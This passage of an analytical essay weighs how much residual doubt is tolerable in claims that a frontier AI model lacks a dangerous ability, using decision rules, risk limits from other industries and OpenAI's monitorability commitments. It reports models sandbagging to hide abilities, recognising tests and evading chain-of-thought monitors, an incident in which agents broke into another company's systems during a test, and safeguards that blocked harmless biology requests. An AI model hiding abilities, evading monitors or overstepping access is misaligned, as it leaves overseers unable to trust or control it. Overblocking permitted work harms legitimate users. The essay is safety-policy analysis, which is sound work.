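Most published figures come from developers' own private tests. Davies and Bearman therefore want someone to repeat the audit with deeper access, either evaluators embedded in the companies or an independent verification organisation. Developers have legitimate reasons to keep raw traces private, since competitors could train models on them and some contain dangerous information. An embedded evaluator could read the traces without removing them from the company. To check an inability claim, that evaluator would also need to fine-tune the model and read transcripts of its failed attempts, including those produced before the developer chose which results to publish.

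## How much doubt may remain

However carefully a developer tests a model, some doubt will remain about a claim that it lacks a dangerous ability. Whether that doubt is acceptable depends on how much harm would follow if the claim were wrong and how much money and effort it would take to guard against that harm.

### A decision rule

Suppose a developer can release a model with or without an extra set of safeguards. Let p be the residual doubt, L the expected loss if the model has the ability and goes unprotected, e the share of that loss the safeguards would prevent, and S their cost. Without the safeguards, the expected loss is p × L. With them, the developer pays S, and an expected loss of p × L × (1 − e) remains. Leaving them out is cheaper only if:

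p × L × e < S

The developer can therefore tolerate doubt of at most S / (L × e). The table applies this rule to the 1.3% doubt that remained in the four-signal example, assuming that the safeguards cost $50 million and would prevent the whole loss.

| Expected loss L | Doubt tolerated | Expected loss at 1.3% doubt | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 10% | $6.5 million | Leave the safeguards out |
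| $10 billion | 0.5% | $130 million | Add the safeguards |

The evidence is the same in both rows, but the verdict flips once L passes about $3.8 billion.

When L is $10 billion, the decision also depends on how the evaluators combined their evidence. If they had wrongly treated the four signals as independent, they would have put the doubt at 0.10% and the expected loss at about $10 million, and left out the safeguards. A readable trace could have justified leaving them out. If the monitor performed as well as OpenAI's did on GPT-5.6 Sol, the doubt would be 0.11% and the expected loss $11 million. If it performed as poorly as OpenAI's did on GPT-6 Astra, the doubt would be 1.2% and the expected loss $120 million, so the developer should pay for the safeguards. On these figures, losing the trace costs $39 million for a single model.

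A developer should enter its average estimates into the rule, because choosing the most convenient ones can easily change the answer. In the example, plausible inputs put the doubt anywhere from 0.3% to 4.3%, and the low end is below the 0.5% limit. Losses should be averaged too. If L is 90% likely to be $500 million and 10% likely to be $100 billion, its average is about $10.5 billion and the tolerable doubt is 0.48%. The less likely outcome accounts for almost all of that average.

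More evidence might bring the doubt under the limit, but gathering it can cost more than it saves. In the example, a fifth signal with a likelihood ratio of 3, which the shared cause could not affect, would cut the doubt to 0.45%. The developer could then leave out the safeguards and face an expected loss of $45 million, $5 million less than the safeguards cost. A test that costs more than $5 million would therefore not be worth running unless it also helps with later models.

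### Who bears the loss

The developer pays for the safeguards, but most of the loss from a disaster would fall on other people. If a company expects to bear only 5% of a $10 billion loss, its L is $500 million, and it will tolerate 10% doubt when the public should tolerate only 0.5%. The two rows of the table could therefore describe the same model, with L covering only the company's loss in one row and the total loss in the other. This is a strong reason not to let developers choose L.

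Competition can lower e, because one company's safeguards prevent less harm if attackers can switch to a rival's unprotected model. With e at 0.3 instead of 1, the tolerable doubt at L = $10 billion rises from 0.5% to 1.7%, so a doubt of 1.3% becomes acceptable. But if every company reasoned this way, they would all leave out safeguards that would have been worthwhile if everyone had adopted them. In *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. It proposes a shared standard so that more cautious companies don't fall behind.

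### What false alarms cost

If 1.3% doubt remains, about 74 of every 75 models with the same evidence lack the ability. Protecting all 75 would cost $3.75 billion, nearly all of it spent on models without the ability.

Real safeguards can be expensive. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company's new security controls increase the computing needed for parts of training by an average of 20%. If those parts cost $1 billion, which is only a guess, the controls would cost $200 million. The tolerable doubt at L = $10 billion would then be 2%, and the verdict in the second row would change. Safeguards can also hinder users, such as the biology researchers whose harmless requests Claude Fable 5 blocked.

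Delay can even make the world less safe. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) sees the need to build defences against other AI systems as the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly. For example, a model that can find security flaws lets defenders fix them before attackers exploit them. S should include the value of that work if a false alarm would delay it. But Pachocki warns that the need for defence must not become an excuse for recklessness. A developer could easily inflate S by counting every benefit of an early release.

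However, S should include only the cost of safeguards that the developer has not already paid for. Because of Astra's cybersecurity rating, OpenAI encrypts copies of the model, restricts access to them and monitors all of the model's tool use. Some of those measures would also help if Astra turned out to have Critical-level ability in biology. If they covered half of a $50 million package, S would be $25 million, and the tolerable doubt at L = $10 billion would fall to 0.25%. A developer that has already secured a model for one reason should therefore demand better evidence before relying on a claim that the model lacks a different dangerous ability.

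### How doubt limits a strong claim

The decision rule treats a model without the ability as harmless. In other industries, engineers usually claim that a system has at most some small probability of failure, y, and they can be wrong about that claim as well. In their 2011 paper on conservative claims, Bishop and colleagues worked out what such a claim supports when the engineers have doubt x about it. With probability 1 − x, the claim is true and the chance of failure is at most y. With probability x, the claim is false, and in the worst case the system is certain to fail. Overall:

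P(failure) ≤ (1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy

If engineers are 99% confident that a system fails at most one time in a million, x is 0.01 and y is 0.000001. The upper bound on the probability of failure is then 1.0001%, or about one in a hundred. Lowering y to one in a billion would barely change it. To support a bound of one in a million, the engineers would need at least 99.9999% confidence, even if their claim were that the system never fails.

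The worst case is too pessimistic for many AI models. A model with a dangerous ability may never cause a disaster, because someone would have to misuse it successfully or the model would have to cause the harm itself. If z is the chance that a capable, unprotected model causes a disaster, the bound becomes (1 − x)y + xz. In the decision rule, z is part of L, so a 1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster gives the same L as a certain loss of $10 billion. A developer that uses a low z needs separate evidence for it, such as how many people would attempt an attack and how often they would fail for other reasons.

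### Limits in other industries

Regulators of aircraft, nuclear sites and workplaces publish numerical limits on risk. The US Federal Aviation Administration sets one for aircraft systems in Advisory Circular 25.1309, and the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation sets targets in its *Safety Assessment Principles* (2014). *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) describes which risks the UK's Health and Safety Executive considers tolerable. Buhl and colleagues include an illustrative limit in their sketch of a safety case for frontier AI.

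| Source | Event | Limit or target |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Aviation Administration | One kind of catastrophic system failure | About 1 in a billion per flight hour |
| ONR | Accidents at a site that kill 100 or more people | 1 in 100,000 a year, with an aim of 1 in 10 million |
| HSE | Death of a worker from a work risk | Intolerable above 1 in 1,000 a year |
| HSE | Death of a member of the public | Intolerable above 1 in 10,000 a year |
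| HSE | Death of any individual | Broadly acceptable below 1 in a million a year |
| HSE | One accident that kills 50 or more people | Intolerable above 1 in 5,000 a year |
| Buhl and colleagues | An AI system causes an event that kills 1,000 or more people | Unacceptable at 1 in 10 million a year or more |

These limits apply to how often an event may happen, whereas residual doubt is about whether a particular model has an ability. To compare them, a developer has to multiply the doubt by the yearly chance that a model with the ability would cause the event. With 1.3% doubt, a model meets the limit in Buhl's sketch only if a version with the ability and no safeguards would cause such an event less than once in 130,000 years. It would be strange to claim this of an ability dangerous enough to have its own threshold.

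If the yearly chance were 1%, the remaining doubt would have to be below 0.001%. Evaluators who began with a 20% chance that the model was capable would need a combined likelihood ratio of about 25,000. To demonstrate that ratio directly, they would have to test about 75,000 models with planted abilities and detect every one with at least one signal.

### What those industries have that AI testing lacks

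The aviation figure comes from an accident record, according to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on the equivalent European rule. Serious accidents had happened about once in every million flight hours, and aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of them. Regulators therefore allowed system failures to cause one serious accident in every ten million flight hours. They assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred potentially catastrophic kinds of failure, so they allowed each kind to occur once in a billion flight hours.

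Frontier AI has no comparable record, but regulators could divide a limit in the same way. Suppose they accepted a 1% chance that at least one frontier model released in a year would have an undetected dangerous ability. With ten releases a year and three abilities to rule out for each, the chance that any single claim is wrong would have to be limited to about 0.03%. If the limit for each claim were 0.5%, the total chance could reach 15% over the year.

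AI models change with each release, often in ways their developers did not predict, while aircraft stay much the same between flights. A model may also recognise a test, which aircraft parts can't do. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes OpenAI calling safety cases "an aspirational north star". The company acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because each advance in ability brings new complexity.

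Even in aviation, testing alone cannot establish that software fails less than once in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, showed why in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). To be 95% confident of such a low failure rate, engineers would have to run the program for about three billion hours without a failure. That is more than 340,000 years for one copy, or 34 years for 10,000 copies running at once. Butler and Finelli found that extrapolating from the rate at which engineers find and fix faults doesn't avoid the problem.

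Engineers who run several separately written versions of a program can't confirm that the versions fail independently without an impractical amount of testing. Aviation regulators therefore require more rigorous development where a failure would be more serious, rather than asking for the probability that the software contains an error. Feakins and colleagues want something similar for AI.

The amount of testing is less of a problem for a developer that needs to reduce doubt only to 0.5%, since about 600 tests without a failure would be enough if every test were a fair trial. Butler and Finelli's point about independence is much more relevant, because a model that hides an ability can pass all 600 tests, and developers have no easy way to show that their other signals would have detected the ability.

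ONR deals with a similar problem by limiting what a site operator may claim. It generally does not accept that backup systems will all fail together less often than once in 100,000 demands, and it expects a more pessimistic figure for complex or novel systems. An AI regulator could similarly set a minimum probability for the shared cause of failure. With a minimum of 1%, the doubt in the four-signal example could not fall below 0.35%, however optimistic the developer was about its model. The regulator would have to choose that minimum largely by judgement, as ONR did, but the choice would not be left to the developer.

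### Fixed limits or proportionate costs

Some people prefer fixed limits to letting each developer weigh costs against risks. Pachocki wants the companies' safety policies to develop into widely mandated standards for continued development, enforced by independent auditors, governments or international bodies. A fixed limit prevents a developer from accepting more doubt by choosing a low L or a high S. It is also better when the worst outcome is so bad that any value assigned to it would be arbitrary.

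A developer could still adjust its estimate of p. In the four-signal example, lowering the estimated chance of a shared cause from 5% to 1.6% reduces the doubt from 1.3% to 0.5%, and nobody has the data to say which estimate is right. A strict numerical limit without rules for estimating the inputs would therefore mainly encourage optimistic estimates. Feakins and colleagues note that safety engineers set an acceptable level of risk as part of the risk assessment that supports a safety case. If AI developers fixed their limits and main assumptions before testing, they would at least find it harder to choose them to suit the results.

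A cost-benefit rule requires safeguards only where they are worth their price, which avoids imposing very expensive measures for a tiny reduction in risk. UK safety law tilts this comparison towards caution. An employer must reduce a risk unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE has not set a single ratio, but at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station it suggested a factor of 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. Adding such a factor, G, to the decision rule gives:

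p × L × e × G < S

In the first row of the table, where L is $500 million, safeguards would save an expected $6.5 million. If G is 2, that counts as $13 million, and the developer can still leave the safeguards out. If G is 10, it counts as $65 million, and the developer has to add them.

HSE combines both approaches. Above the upper limit, a risk is intolerable whatever its benefits, except in extraordinary circumstances. Between the two limits, the employer has to weigh the costs of reducing the risk further. Below the lower limit, regulators usually ask for little more. This seems a better model for AI than either approach alone. A fixed upper limit would stop a developer from using its profits to justify a large risk of catastrophe, while the cost comparison would still favour cheap safeguards when the doubt was already low.

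### When to abandon the inability claim

A developer can also stop trying to prove that the model lacks the ability and instead safeguard it as though it had the ability. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) describes this as necessary once a model is too powerful for an inability argument. But a developer may need to do it earlier, because the evidence can be too weak to show inability even when the model lacks the ability.

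Because a shared cause limits the combined likelihood ratio, it also puts a floor under the doubt. If π is the initial probability that the model is capable, and c the probability that a shared cause defeats every signal if it is, the doubt cannot fall below:

πc / (πc + 1 − π)

With π at 20% and c at 5%, this floor is 1.2%. That is low enough for a developer that can tolerate 10% doubt, but one that can tolerate only 0.5% can't reach that level by adding more evidence of the same kind. It would have to bring c below 2% or find evidence of a kind the shared cause can't affect. If it can't do either for less than the safeguards would cost, it should abandon the claim.

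OpenAI did something like this for cybersecurity in the summer of 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that the company temporarily slowed scaling to strengthen its safeguards. It acted on preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold, without waiting for a final answer. The other reason was the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test, so doubt about Astra's ability only partly explains the decision.

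Developers also need evidence that their safeguards work, and some safeguards depend on the same readable reasoning whose loss weakened the claim that the model lacks the ability. A filter can block help with dangerous biology by reading only requests and answers, but a monitor meant to stop the model from causing harm on its own may need to read the reasoning to distinguish an attack from ordinary work. Schulz argues that if any prompt could let a widely used model evade its monitor, the developer must assume that the model can evade it. By that standard, OpenAI's results rule out relying only on a monitor that reads the reasoning to control Astra on tasks that need little written reasoning.

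Developers can reduce this dependence by combining safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, including sandboxes that isolate a model during training. A sandbox can work even when the model's reasoning cannot be read, but it is much less useful after release, when people want the model to work on their own computers and accounts. OpenAI then relies more on the model's alignment and on controls built into the surrounding system.

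If the safeguards in the $10 billion example prevented 90% of the loss, they would still be worth buying at 1.3% doubt, but an expected loss of $13 million would remain. If the remaining risk is too high, the developer has to withhold the model. OpenAI did that with GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Withholding a model prevents nearly all the harm from its release but also gives up the benefits, so S is much larger than for a filter. Someone could still steal the model, or employees could misuse it inside the company.

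### OpenAI's unspecified limit

In the Astra system card, published in September 2026, OpenAI committed not to let its models become harder to monitor "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It did not specify the limit, but promised to share more about its approach in the coming months. The monitoring need not rely on the reasoning trace, since OpenAI would also accept monitoring based on activations or a combination of methods.

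Three days later, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed" and predicted that confidence in monitoring would increasingly hold back AI progress. In November, Pachocki proposed that all developers observe common limits on their models until monitoring reached a "concrete milestone", such as a successor to trace monitors. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites Reuters, which found that the proposal did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

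At the end of the month, OpenAI added that the conditions for passing the first shared capability threshold should focus on monitorability. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company still did not say where that threshold should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. None of these statements gives a figure for the loss of monitoring that OpenAI would refuse to accept.

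OpenAI may soon need a published limit. Its researchers concluded in November that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scale them up. According to the system card that thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra was already better than its predecessor at evading trace monitors in some tests. Without a published limit, outsiders can't tell whether that brought OpenAI closer to stopping or the company had already gone further than it meant to in September.

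A developer could derive such a limit from how much doubt it will accept. If the shared cause in the four-signal example is always sandbagging, a monitor with no false alarms would have to catch at least 68% of it to reduce the doubt to 0.5%. OpenAI's specialised monitor did much better than that on Sol's multiple-choice answers and much worse on Astra's, so only Sol would have passed.
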